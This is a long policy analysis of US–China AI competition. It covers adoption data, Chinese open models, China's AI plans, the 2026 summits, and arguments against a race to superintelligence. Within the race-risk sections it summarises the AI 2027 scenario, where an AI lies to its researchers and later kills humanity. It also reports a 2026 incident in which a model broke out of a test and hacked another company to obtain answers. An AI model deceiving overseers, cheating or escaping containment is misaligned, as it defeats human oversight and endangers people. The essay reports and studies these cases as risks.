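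OpenAI has a stake in the answer. It concludes that the United States has "a clear path" to lasting leadership, a path that includes faster construction of the data centres OpenAI needs. It also competes with Chinese companies for foreign customers. OpenAI's *Chinese Progress at the Front* (2025) warned that the Chinese start-up Zhipu AI was offering governments a rival to the company's own programme, OpenAI for Countries.

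### How many firms and workers use AI

All three powers have official statistics on domestic AI adoption, but the bodies that collect them ask different questions. In the United States, about a quarter of businesses now say they use AI, according to the Census Bureau's regular survey. Part of the rise came from a change in wording. Until late 2025, the bureau asked whether a business had used AI in the previous two weeks "in producing goods or services", and about 10% said yes. It then asked about use in any business function, which includes work such as accounting and advertising. The share jumped to about 17%, although companies had hardly changed what they did.

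Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, found that 20% of EU companies used AI in 2025, up from 13.5% a year earlier. Eurostat leaves out companies with fewer than ten employees, whereas the Census Bureau includes them. This probably makes Europe look better, because small European companies use AI much less than large ones. In 2025, 17% of those with 10 to 49 employees used it, compared with 55% of those with 250 or more. However, the European figure is from 2025 and the American one is from late 2026, which makes Europe look worse. The two figures do not establish a large transatlantic gap in either direction. The differences within the EU are much bigger, from 42% of companies in Denmark to 5% in Romania.

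Consultancies report far higher numbers. In McKinsey's 2025 survey, 88% of respondents said their organisation regularly used AI in at least one function. By that measure, a global company counts as using AI if a single department regularly uses a chatbot, whereas the Census Bureau's survey counts a family restaurant equally with a large company. People who answer a consultancy's questionnaire about AI are also more likely than most to work somewhere that uses it.

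The state-run China Internet Network Information Center reported 515 million users of generative AI in June 2025, or 36.5% of China's population. Eurostat's nearest equivalent for that year is 33% of people aged 16 to 74 in the EU. These shares are close, but neither measures use at work. Only 15% of people in the EU survey had used generative AI for their jobs, though this understates use among workers because the base includes students and pensioners. The polling firm Gallup found that 45% of American employees used AI at work at least a few times a year in the third quarter of 2025, but only 10% used it every day. An American official could therefore use the same Gallup survey to claim a big lead over Europe or to raise alarm about low use.

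No figure for Chinese companies matches the American and European ones closely enough to rank all three powers. A deeper problem is that Ding's theory is about companies that reorganise their work, and surveys that ask only whether a company uses AI do not count those. A company that bought one electric motor in 1900 "used electricity", but its productivity barely moved. Frequency of use is slightly more informative, and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that near-daily use of AI more than doubled in Epoch AI's polling.

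### Who uses Chinese models abroad

Chinese developers have done well at getting foreigners to download their models. Dong Jielin's (2026) essay in China's Economic Observer, *Three Projections for the Future of the Chinese and American AI Industries*, reports that Chinese open-weight models account for 41% of downloads from Hugging Face, the American site where developers share models. These models receive less than 4% of what users spend on models through Vercel, an American cloud platform.

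Neither figure accurately measures Chinese models' share of use. Downloads tend to overstate it because they are free, and one developer may download a dozen models and keep none. Spending tends to understate it because Chinese models are cheap. If they cost a tenth as much as their rivals for the same amount of text, 4% of the spending would buy 29% of the text. At a third of the price, it would buy 11%. Spending through Vercel also excludes companies that run downloaded models on their own computers. Actual use probably lies between the two figures, but Vercel's customers are only one group of the world's developers.

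The quality of Chinese models deters foreign users less than it once did. Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July 2026, shortly before a conference in Shanghai at which China promoted its own organisation for international AI cooperation. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) reports that the model ranked third on the Vals Index, a comparison of leading models, behind two from Anthropic. Unlike those two, Kimi K3 is open-weight. Noema's *China’s Open AI Models Are Advancing Its Global Soft Power* quotes the AI researcher Andrew Ng, who calls open release a "brilliant move" because it also spreads knowledge quickly among Chinese companies.

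Free models still need chips, however. Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters would need the memory of 35 Nvidia H100 chips if stored at one byte each, or 18 at half a byte. A ministry or bank outside China would probably run the model on American hardware, perhaps in an American company's data centre. Dong argues that China's success in distribution therefore depends on American infrastructure. Chinese developers pay for the training, while most of the money goes to chipmakers, cloud companies and makers of the software that connects a model to a customer's data and tools.

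Foreign use therefore brings China less than a share of 41% suggests. Beijing cannot switch off a model that a foreign company has already downloaded, though the company may come to depend on later versions. Under Ding's theory, a country that downloads a model can gain much of the economic benefit without paying to develop it.

The US government could limit this trade. According to Dong, American officials have discussed restricting or banning Chinese models in the United States, and in July 2026 Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and others signed an open letter against early limits on open-weight models. Several signatories sell chips or computing services, so they earn money whichever model a customer runs.

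### What falling prices mean for a latecomer

Waiting makes AI much cheaper. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) tracks the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks, or standard tests, which cover mathematics, science and games of skill such as chess. That cost fell 13-fold a year. The full report, *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026), gives the fall as about 47% a quarter since 2023, which is equivalent.

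In their best-known example, the price fell faster than the trend. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question, a 750-fold fall. At the trend rate of 13-fold a year, the price would have fallen about 47-fold.

Other estimates are lower. *The Price of Progress* (2025), an MIT study, finds a fall of roughly 5- to 10-fold a year. It cites earlier work in which the annual fall was 24.5-fold on one mathematics test and only 3.2-fold on another, so the rate depends heavily on the task. Dong's figure for GPT-4-level models, a hundredfold fall in three years, works out to less than fivefold a year. Even these lower rates are very fast by the standards of other technologies.

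If prices fall 13-fold a year, which is Epoch AI's rate, an AI task that costs $1 million today will cost about $77,000 in a year and $6,000 in two. If they fall fivefold a year, it will cost $200,000 and then $40,000. At Epoch AI's rate, a country that starts a year late can buy 13 times as much AI of last year's ability as an early adopter could with the same budget. It may not even need a supplier, because the best open models that ran on a consumer graphics card in 2025 were a year or less behind the frontier, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*.

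That makes delay worthwhile for some uses, but the AI is often a small part of the cost of using it. Suppose a group of hospitals plans to automate its paperwork for $1 million, of which $100,000 pays for the AI and the rest for new software, staff training and changed procedures. After a year's wait the AI costs about $8,000, so the project is 9% cheaper. But if the automation would have saved the hospitals $300,000 that year, waiting loses them more than three times what it saves. If the AI made up $900,000 of the original cost, waiting would save about $830,000 and be the better choice.

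Falling prices therefore remove only one obstacle. Nobody expects the cost of retraining nurses or rewriting hospital procedures to fall 13-fold in a year. As AI itself becomes almost free, the differences between countries depend increasingly on how fast their people and institutions can change, as Ding argues. Proposals to reform European labour markets aim to speed up that change.

How much a country loses by lagging in AI depends on how much growth AI brings. If AI adds one percentage point a year to growth, a country that always stays one year behind will be about 1% poorer than it could have been, and the gap will not widen. A ten-year lag would cost it nearly a tenth of its income. If AI added ten points a year, a one-year lag would cost about as much. Europe could live comfortably with a one-year lag at the slower rate, but much less comfortably at the faster one.

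### When a new capability spreads in weeks

Ding's history may be a poor guide to how fast AI will spread. Electricity needed wires, power stations and new factories, whereas AI reaches people through phones and computers they already own. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and by the autumn of 2025 more than 700 million people used it every week. In OpenAI's *Introducing Our Chief Futurist* (February 2026), Josh Achiam says that the industrial revolution took centuries and the internet revolution decades, and he expects AI to transform the world in just a few years. By Roodman and Bye's measure, AI is also getting cheaper 54 times as fast as electricity did in the century up to 1973.

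Businesses can get access to AI faster than they can reorganise around it, though. Four years after ChatGPT appeared, about three-quarters of American businesses still tell the Census Bureau that they do not use AI. AI could speed up the reorganisation if it learned to write the new software, train the staff and run the procedures itself. Stewart reports an Epoch AI estimate that the world could soon have up to nearly 2 billion AI agents at work, if they run on cheap models. A company can add agents faster than it can hire engineers, so if agents could do the reorganising, a shortage of skilled people would hold a country back less than it did when computers were spreading.

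Sasha Baker, also of OpenAI, makes a different argument in the same newsletter. She describes a "capability overhang", a gap between what AI can already do and what institutions use it for, which remains until someone changes doctrine or buys the right system. If one country closes the gap quickly, the balance of power could shift faster than its rivals' planners expect. She warns governments against waiting for certainty, though OpenAI has a commercial interest in this advice because it has AI to sell them. Baker and Ding both argue that the advantage goes to whoever uses the technology well, but they disagree about whether that takes decades.

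For hacking and AI-automated research, having the best model early can matter a great deal even if most of the country never uses it. An intelligence agency can start using a model that finds software flaws within weeks, with a small team and no change to the rest of the economy. Firefox's makers got their results from Claude Mythos Preview within a month, and an attacker with the same access could have worked just as fast. AI-automated research also needs only a few companies to adopt it, and Stewart mentions soaring spending on AI coding inside OpenAI.

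There is less evidence of actual harm than the argument suggests. Stewart links to Epoch AI data in which cyber incidents have stayed flat since Anthropic released its Fable 5 model. Incident counts miss successful espionage, which victims may not notice for years, so states may still have gained an advantage. But the counts do suggest that better hacking tools have not yet produced a wave of visible attacks.

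Defence against such attacks still depends on diffusion. A country with early access to the best model can find the flaws in its software first, but they remain open until hospitals, power companies and town councils install the repairs. Many of these organisations run old systems and employ few people who know how to update them. An attacker can use a few weeks' lead at once, whereas defenders also need the widespread, ordinary skill that Ding's theory is about.

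## What China says it wants from AI, and whether it is racing

China's published AI policy is mostly about getting AI into use, which is what Jeffrey Ding's theory would recommend. Most American scenarios instead have China racing the United States to AGI, meaning that its government prioritizes getting there first over other uses for its chips, money and engineers. China certainly competes with the United States for customers and military strength, but a country can do that without racing in this sense.

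### The AI+ Initiative

In August 2025 the State Council (2025), China's cabinet, told ministries and provincial governments to spread AI through six fields: science and technology, industry, consumption, people's livelihoods, governance and global cooperation. It wants the "penetration rate" of smart devices and AI agents to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. It also wants China to have fully become an "intelligent economy and smart society" by 2035. None of these targets concerns AGI or the strength of China's best model.

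The targets don't define what has to exceed 70%. Smart devices include phones, computers, cars and watches with AI built in, so much of the rise could come from people replacing old phones. That would not change how factories and offices work. Surveys that ask companies only whether they use AI have the same weakness. Other parts of the initiative are closer to the skill infrastructure that Ding considers decisive. The State Council wants AI taught at every level of education, more tolerance for trials that fail, and course credit for students who contribute to open-source projects.

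China has a separate AI programme for manufacturing. The government plans to select 1,000 benchmark enterprises and build up two or three companies that dominate their ecosystems worldwide, according to the *Implementation Opinions on the “AI + Manufacturing” Special Initiative*, translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

Robots matter a great deal in these plans. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told a US House committee in April 2026 that Beijing sees physical uses of AI as a good match for China's strength in manufacturing and electronics. In his testimony, *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, Chan (2026) reports that the Chinese company Unitree made over 5,000 humanoid robots in 2025, and that carmakers are trying such robots on their assembly lines. Local governments have helped set up laboratories where people operate robots by hand to produce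 training data. American companies still lead in self-driving cars and in the models that control robots, but they may find it harder to build the machines in large numbers.

Chan says that Chinese policymakers are not aiming for AGI. But they do want to lead in AI. The State Council's *New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* (2017) aimed to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. The AI+ Initiative also calls for stronger basic models and very large computing clusters. An agent that can run a bank's back office needs a strong model, so even a government that cared only about adoption would pay for better models.

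### What China proposes for the rest of the world

The State Council calls AI an "international public good". It wants the technology to be open-source, offers to help poorer countries build their own AI capabilities, and supports the United Nations as the main channel for governing AI. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization. *Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research* (Gallo, Di Clemente and Lengyel, 2026) describes the organization as a Chinese attempt to lead global governance by coordinating regulation, at a time when Washington has loosened its own rules.

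Their study gives some idea of who might be receptive. Using nearly two million AI papers published from 1990 to 2021, they compared the number of papers countries wrote together with the number expected from each country's total output. In the last five years of the data, the United States had unusually strong ties with 46 countries and China with only 17. The trend favoured China, however, especially among developing countries. In Europe, Britain and Germany moved towards the United States and away from China, while France, Italy and the Netherlands moved closer to both. But scientists who write papers together do not decide their governments' foreign policy, and the data end before ChatGPT's release.

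Chinese leaders also say that people must stay in control of AI. Xi Jinping said so in Washington in September 2026, according to *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026), while Donald Trump has repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity. But human control can also mean control by the state. The State Council wants AI to help with "public security early warning" and with precisely identifying information online. Anthropic has these uses in mind when it warns against the Communist Party leading at the frontier of AI.

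### The evidence for and against a race

Some Chinese developers do want to build AGI. Chan names DeepSeek and Alibaba, and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in September 2025 that superintelligence was the ultimate goal. Their ambitions do not show what the government wants. If Beijing were determined to build AGI first, it would probably concentrate its scarce chips in one or two projects. Instead, dozens of companies build competitive models, according to *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026). One is the food-delivery company Meituan, which trained LongCat 2.0 entirely on Chinese chips.

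Spending also suggests that China is not racing. Alibaba plans to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, or about $18 billion a year, whereas Microsoft spent around $80 billion in 2025. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend a combined $650 billion in 2026. China has a new state-backed venture capital fund of $138 billion, with robotics among its main targets. Even if the fund spent all its money on AI in a single year, it would spend about a fifth of what the four American companies planned for 2026.

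China's low spending does not clearly show that it has chosen not to race, because a country unable to race would also spend little. Chan thinks shortages of chips and capital, as well as Beijing's own priorities, explain why China concentrates on efficiency, adoption and robots.

China's drive to make its own chips is the clearest sign of urgency. Chan compares it to the Manhattan Project, and the latest five-year plan calls for "extraordinary measures" to overcome American export controls. But China would want its own chips for factories and hospitals as much as for AGI, because the United States could cut off the supply in either case. In September 2025 Chinese regulators reportedly told large technology companies to stop buying one of the chips Nvidia had designed for China. That fits a plan for long-term independence better than a rush to AGI, since a government in a rush would more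 likely let its companies buy every good chip they could get.

Chan says China's armed forces and security agencies have long wanted AI for both attack and defence, but the Cairo Review essay says that all the companies developing China's most advanced models are civilian and have little or no connection to the armed forces. Both could be true, because an army can download an open-weight model without its developer's help. A military build-up would not show that China was racing towards AGI, because better drones and faster intelligence analysis don't require it.

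In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) concluded in October that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". They see neither the secrecy nor the technology controls of the nuclear arms race, and no Chinese attempt, at least in public, to reach superintelligence first. They also point out that the United States has loosened its chip controls several times, which a government fully committed to a race would be unlikely to do.

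The paper's conclusion is reasonable, but it rests mainly on English-language commentary from 2025 and early 2026 rather than on a study of Chinese documents. The words "in public" also matter, because a secret programme would not appear in a policy paper. The paper quotes the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who calls the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". That may be right about superintelligence, but it would be wrong about competition in general, because Beijing has had its own plans for leadership since 2017.

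American reactions to Chinese progress are poor evidence of Chinese aims. *The 'AI Arms Race' is Unhinged* (Liu and Widder, 2026) compares the American response to DeepSeek's R1 model with the response to Sputnik, the satellite the Soviet Union launched in 1957. In each case, American politicians treated one launch as proof that their country was falling behind. But the Soviet government was competing with the United States over missiles and space, while DeepSeek began as a side project at a hedge fund.

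### How Chinese officials and scholars see the competition

Chinese state media do track how China's AI compares with America's. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) opens with an estimate that the best Chinese models perform only about 3% worse than American ones, then quotes three Chinese experts who disagree about how much this means.

Zhang Yaqin, who founded an AI institute at Tsinghua University, is the most confident. He thinks China's lag has shrunk from two or three years to two or three months, and that China is finding its own way in efficient models, open source and industrial uses. Yu Xiaohui, who used to run a government research institute for information technology, agrees that Chinese models match foreign ones in basic abilities but finds them weaker at difficult reasoning and at using tools. An AI customer-service agent often doesn't need to be very good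 at either, but AI-automated research depends on both. China could therefore be close enough for most of the AI+ Initiative and still be some way behind in a race to AGI. Tang Jie, a computer scientist at Tsinghua, wants China to make more breakthroughs of its own instead of improving on other people's ideas.

The export controls that Beijing condemns have also helped Chinese chipmakers. According to Chan, Chinese chips made up nearly 41% of the country's AI chip sales in 2025, whereas Nvidia had at least 90% of the market before 2023. Model developers bear much of the burden of this shift. Yu complains that Chinese chips often use different software systems, so developers spend extra time adapting their models to each one. Planners in Beijing may accept the extra work for the sake of independence, but engineers trying to match OpenAI have more reason to want Nvidia's chips back.

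The Union of Concerned Scientists' *China and the United States Are Racing Towards Different Ends in AI* argues that Chinese leaders are open to the idea that sharing what China has learned may serve its interests. The State Council's support for open source is consistent with this, although free models also win foreign users for Chinese companies. Others, like DeepSeek's Liu Shengyu, worry more about Anthropic getting ahead, and people who share his view might well race even if the State Council preferred to build robots.

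### The talks of September to November 2026

Trump and Xi met in Washington in late September. Afterwards the White House published a fact sheet announcing a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, and a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". China's State Council confirmed both in writing the next day. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two statements, which are nearly identical except that the Chinese one uses "AI" wherever the American one uses "SI".

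The White House said that the United States and China had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", but the Chinese government then published a statement that did not use the term (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). An American account of what China has agreed to therefore needs checking against a Chinese one, even on a minor point.

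Neither government has made clear what counts as an incident. If an American company's AI agent escaped from a test and broke into a Chinese hospital's computers, Washington might or might not have to tell Beijing. Berkowitz also notes that the kind of notice each side would give is unclear. The channel is bilateral, so European governments would have to rely on Washington or Beijing to pass on a warning.

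The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that they agreed to set up "minimum guardrails" for AI safety and that Washington had tightened its chip controls just before the meeting. Trump said they had talked about superintelligence but did not define the term.

The day after Trump and Xi met, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the two had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The News International's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans* (2026) quotes him as saying "any military decisions". Voice of America reported in November that no written statement released after the talks contained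 this agreement. The columnist Catherine Thorbecke wrote in December that, in China's account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", a phrase that does not mention armed forces.

Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the understanding would work. "Involved" could mean that an officer approves every strike, or that an officer launches a swarm of drones and lets the AI choose the targets. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi made a narrower agreement that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments put it in writing. Bessent's version covers far more, but Beijing has not publicly committed to it.

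### What would show that Beijing had changed course

The clearest sign that China is racing to build AGI would be a State Council document or five-year plan that made AGI a national goal with a target date. Beijing might prefer to keep such a goal secret, so what it does with researchers and chips may be better evidence.

The two signs of a race that Rendall and colleagues found missing, secrecy and technology controls, are fairly easy to watch for. Chinese developers still release many of their best models openly, along with technical reports on how they built them. One company might stop because it wanted to charge for its work, but several stopping at about the same time on government orders would be much stronger evidence that China is racing, especially if Beijing also restricted their researchers' contacts abroad.

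A large secret project would be hard to supply with chips. By Epoch AI's estimates, a project as big as OpenAI's research effort in 2025 would have taken about half the compute Chinese companies owned, even counting smuggled chips. Alibaba, Tencent and their customers would have noticed losing that much, although compute rented abroad could have made up part of the loss.

Washington may now license sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China, which could also help show whether China lacks the chips to race or does not want to. If Beijing let companies buy large numbers of H200s and they used most of them to serve customers, a chip shortage would no longer explain why China was not racing. If officials instead directed the chips into one very large training run, the American scenarios would look much more accurate.

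## The case against a race

China does not appear to be racing to build superintelligence, but it might start if its leaders believed the United States was. Some researchers think such a race would be more dangerous than a Chinese lead. They agree with Leopold Aschenbrenner that superintelligence could upend the balance of power, but conclude that nobody should hurry to build it.

### The story of AI 2027

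*AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, is the best-known scenario of this kind. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, that leads the world in AI. Axios' *First look* reports that Vice President JD Vance read the scenario.

In 2026 China is falling behind because it lacks compute. It sends every new chip it can make or smuggle to one data centre, which ends up with 10% of the world's AI compute, about as much as a single top American company. In early 2027 OpenBrain automates coding, and its AI soon speeds up the rest of its research. China cannot keep up in software, so it steals the parameters of OpenBrain's best model. Washington finds out and gets more involved in the company, but the theft has already shortened the American lead.

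OpenBrain's researchers then discover that their AI has been lying to them about research that might have exposed its real goals. The news leaks and causes an outcry. The company and senior defence officials must decide whether to carry on or go back to a weaker model. The evidence is frightening but speculative, China is only a few months behind, and the people deciding would lose power if they slowed down.

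In the first ending, they carry on. The government deploys the AI throughout the armed forces, and the AI uses the race with China to argue for giving it more to do. Once it has enough robots, it kills everyone with a bioweapon. In the second ending, Washington merges the leading American projects and brings in outside researchers. The merged project switches to a type of AI whose reasoning people can read, and builds a superintelligence that obeys a committee of company leaders and officials. By then China also has a superintelligence, which is weaker and which nobody controls. The American AI offers it resources in deep space in return for cooperation.

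The plot depends on the length of the lead. OpenBrain could go back to the weaker model and still finish first if it were two years ahead, but with a lead of only a few months, any pause might let China win. In the scenario, research goes 4 times as fast as it would with humans alone once AI codes better than humans, 25 times as fast once it is also the better researcher, and later 250 times as fast. At those speeds, a three-month lead equals one year, six years and 62 years of human research, so pausing appears to give up the most research when AI is most dangerous.

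The scenario's near-term predictions have been fairly accurate. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) credits it with predicting how quickly coding agents would take over in early 2026, and something like the Trump administration's fight over Anthropic's Fable model. The blog's author helped write *AI 2027*, so this is not an independent assessment. The scenario's estimate of China's compute was also close, if smuggled chips are included, but China has not put its new chips into one giant project.

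*AI 2027* has superintelligence arriving by the end of 2027, but its forecasters now expect the most dramatic events later. In an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, gave the end of 2028 as his median date for the full automation of AI research. The group's newest scenario has superintelligence arriving in 2030 if governments do nothing.

### The Manhattan Trap

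In November 2024 a commission of the US Congress recommended that the country try to develop AGI before China does, through a programme like the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. Katzke and Futerman (2024) replied in *The Manhattan Trap* that the usual reasons for such a race are also reasons to avoid it.

The argument for racing assumes that the first country with superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and act rationally to survive. The advantage would be decisive only if the technology improved in a sudden leap, since rivals could keep up with gradual progress, and if it could overcome nuclear deterrence. Katzke and Futerman ask what else would follow if both assumptions were true, without defending either.

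One consequence is a risk of war. If an American AI could soon disarm China's nuclear forces, Beijing would have a strong reason to attack the data centres or chip factories before the AI was ready. It might use cyberattacks or conventional weapons and hope that the war stayed limited. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways for the United States to avoid this risk, and none helps the case for racing:

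- China might not realise what superintelligence could do, but then it would not be racing either.
- The United States might hide its project, but data centres of the necessary size are hard to hide.
- China might expect to win the race itself, but then the race would be too close to leave time for safety.

Spying makes the problem worse, because China keeps pace with the American project if its spies can get into it and has more reason to attack if they can't.

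A second consequence is a higher risk of losing control of AI. A system that could defeat every army would also threaten the country that built it. And if a decisive advantage requires a sudden leap in ability, engineers would have very little time to learn how to control the system.

Power would also become more concentrated within the winning country. The company, project leader or security agency in charge of the AI would gain the same advantage over other Americans that the United States had gained over China. Katzke and Futerman conclude that a race to protect democracy from a Chinese superintelligence could end democracy in America. Even the optimistic ending of *AI 2027* depends on a small committee using its power well.

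The argument works well against Aschenbrenner, who accepts both premises. It is less effective against Anthropic, which wants to hold China back through export controls and does not propose a crash programme. Katzke and Futerman themselves say that a country can seek a general technological advantage without racing to superintelligence. The argument does not apply to someone who expects AI to change military power gradually, as electricity did, but such a person has little reason to race.

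The paper is weaker on how to stop a race. It argues that inspectors could fairly easily tell a superintelligence project apart from civilian AI, because the project would need the very largest data centres and the economy would not yet depend on it. But in 2026, the companies closest to superintelligence are also selling AI to hundreds of millions of people. Inspectors would have to find out what a data centre was training, which they could not infer from its size alone.

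### Being overtaken, war and loss of control

Rendall and colleagues warn of three risks in a race, two of them familiar from earlier arms races. The first is that the United States could lose. An American sprint could lead Beijing to put its chips, engineers and electricity into a single large effort, creating the rival Washington feared. China could also steal any advances the United States made.

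The second risk is war. Governments can count each other's missiles but have no reliable way to compare AI systems, so both sides might enter a crisis expecting to win. Faster weapons would leave leaders less time to think, which could tempt some of them to let AI decide whether to launch nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union's "dead hand" system is a precedent for automating such a decision. A race would also raise tensions over Taiwan and its chip factories.

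Rendall and colleagues are less convinced than Katzke and Futerman that fear of superintelligence would provoke a deliberate attack. Many leaders would probably dismiss the idea as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine China or the United States bombing a nuclear power to stop something that looks harmless. Rendall and colleagues think an attack would become more likely if one government saw clear signs that the other's AI was rapidly improving itself.

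The third risk, losing control of the AI, is new. In a 2023 survey, 40% of AI researchers saw at least an even chance that AI would be seeking power by 2043. These are only opinions about the future, but some of the behaviour that worries researchers has already appeared. Kokotajlo describes a 2026 incident in which an OpenAI model used previously unknown software flaws to break out of a test and hack another company, Hugging Face, in search of the answers. The model was trying to cheat, not to take over the world, but it still got past security that its developers had relied on.

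Rendall and colleagues doubt that a ban would last, because better algorithms will eventually let people build superintelligence on ordinary hardware. They have more hope for shared safety research. During the Cold War the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. An American company that learned how to keep AI under control would have a similar reason to share the method with its Chinese rivals, since a disaster in China could also kill Americans.

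### Whether a lead would buy time for safety

Aschenbrenner's answer to the third risk is a lead long enough to use part of it for safety work. His critics reply that the race uses up that time. Katzke and Futerman imagine a US government that sees a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build it if the US does not, which it considers just as bad. That government would build superintelligence and accept the 10% risk, even though humanity might not survive. An agreement that cut the Chinese risk below 10% would reverse the decision.

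They also describe the choice as a game between two countries. The table uses their numbers and gives the American payoff first. Their own version reverses the payoffs when only one country races, which does not fit their argument.

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| The United States holds back | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| The United States races | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

If China holds back, the United States gets a payoff of 10 by also holding back and 2 by racing. If China races, the United States gets 0 by holding back and 1 by racing. Each country does best by copying the other, which game theorists call a trust dilemma. If *p* is the chance that China holds back, holding back is worth 10*p* to the United States and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*). Holding back is better when *p* is more than one in nine, or about 11%. Katzke and Futerman therefore argue that even inspections that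 are far from perfect could be good enough.

The argument depends on the 2 in the table, which is what a country gets by racing alone. If it were 8, the United States would need to be at least 33% confident that China would hold back for holding back to be the better choice. If it were more than 10, racing would be better whatever China did. The game would then be a prisoner's dilemma, in which both countries race although both would prefer that neither did.

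Whether the figure should be high or low depends largely on safety. Suppose, as an illustration, that winning alone is worth 16 if the AI stays under control and nothing if it does not. If a long lead gives the winner an 80% chance of keeping control, winning alone is worth 12.8 on average, and Aschenbrenner is right. If the race leaves only a few months for safety work and the chance falls to 25%, winning alone is worth 4, and his critics are right, provided that the United States is at least 14% confident that China will hold back. The two positions break even at a 62.5% chance of control.

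A lead gives a country limited time to slow down. A country that is 12 months ahead can stop for 12 months, or work at half speed for 24, before its rival catches up. Either way, it has delayed its AI by 12 months. If it had brought dangerous AI forward by three years to win that lead, it would have lost two years of safety research overall. Tarun Chhabra of Anthropic put the current American lead at six to nine months. Kokotajlo thinks making superintelligence safe will probably take more than a year, and he isn't sure that even a decade would be enough.

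The calculation may be too pessimistic for two reasons. Chinese progress depends heavily on American progress, as Kokotajlo says, so China might slow down too if America did. Months late in the race may also be much more useful for safety than early ones, because AI could do most of the safety research by then. Kokotajlo thinks that a billion fast AI researchers could plausibly solve the problem in a few years if they were honest. Dishonest ones could hide their real goals until it was too late, and the extra research would be worthless.

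The leader would also have to want to use its lead to improve safety. Rendall and colleagues point out that the Trump administration seeks global dominance in AI and has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would be under control. Axios reported in July 2026 that the administration had only just come around to the idea of AI safety.

### Deterrence through sabotage

Katzke and Futerman fear that countries would attack their rivals' AI projects, but Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang think the threat of such attacks could prevent a race and keep the peace. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, they call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one country tried to dominate the world through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project, perhaps first with cyberattacks and, as a last resort, by bombing data centres. A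 government that expects this has little reason to try. The three believe the superpowers are already in this position, because AI projects are fairly easy to damage.

Rendall and colleagues are not sure that cyberattacks would stop a large project, and bombing would mean attacking a nuclear power, so a threat of sabotage might not be believable. Sabotage might also only delay the project, since a company can keep copies of its model elsewhere.

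Governments would also struggle to know when to act. Radar can detect a missile launch, and both sides know it. The blog post *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, criticising a related proposal, points out that no such signal exists for AI. A government would have to rely on experts who often disagree, so it might attack a harmless project or wait until the dangerous one had finished.

### The agreement in AI 2040

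In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published Plan A, a proposal for avoiding both endings of *AI 2027*. The group's *AI 2040* calls the plan "a recommendation, not a prediction". It would delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040 through an agreement between the United States and China that other countries would later join.

hardlyworking1, in *Executive summary*, sets out the opening steps. Governments declare their compute, the world stops training new models for a while, and a long negotiation follows. Training then resumes under a shared ceiling on ability, which both countries raise together. In the mid-2030s they pause at AI as good as the best human experts and use it to work on safety. Companies must publish how they train their models, so that others can spot dangerous methods and catch up.

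Life would still change very fast under Plan A. At peak growth, the economy would roughly double each year, and by 2036–37 only 8% of Americans would have jobs. The group gives Plan A, or something like it, a 5–20% chance. Even if it happens, Kokotajlo sees about a 15% chance of total catastrophe.

Neither country would have to trust the other's word, because together they would control the supply of new chips, find nearly all the existing ones and move them to data centres that both could inspect. Devices there would show what the chips were doing. Kokotajlo says that the first round of equipment would cost less than $10 billion and add 0.1–1% to the price of a new data centre. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests that inspectors could visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras straight away. But Harack (2025), in *Verification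 for International AI Governance*, sees severe political obstacles to inspecting AI in weapons.

The group expects to find 98.5% of existing chips. It calculates that a secret project using the remaining 1.5% would need more than a decade to reach runaway self-improvement. That figure assumes a good deal of cooperation. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smuggled chips in China alone make up about 3% of world compute, and nobody outside China knows where they all are. Friedman adds in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that the group's own assessment lists essential inspection systems that do not exist yet.

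Each country would also get the means to punish a breach. The United States would build its new data centres in places such as Mongolia, and China would build in Canada, where the other side could destroy them without starting a world war. The chips would need regular "continue" messages from the rival country to keep running. If the agreement collapsed, both would be left with roughly the compute they had before it. The plan would thus make sabotage part of a treaty, with clearer rules about what each side may attack.

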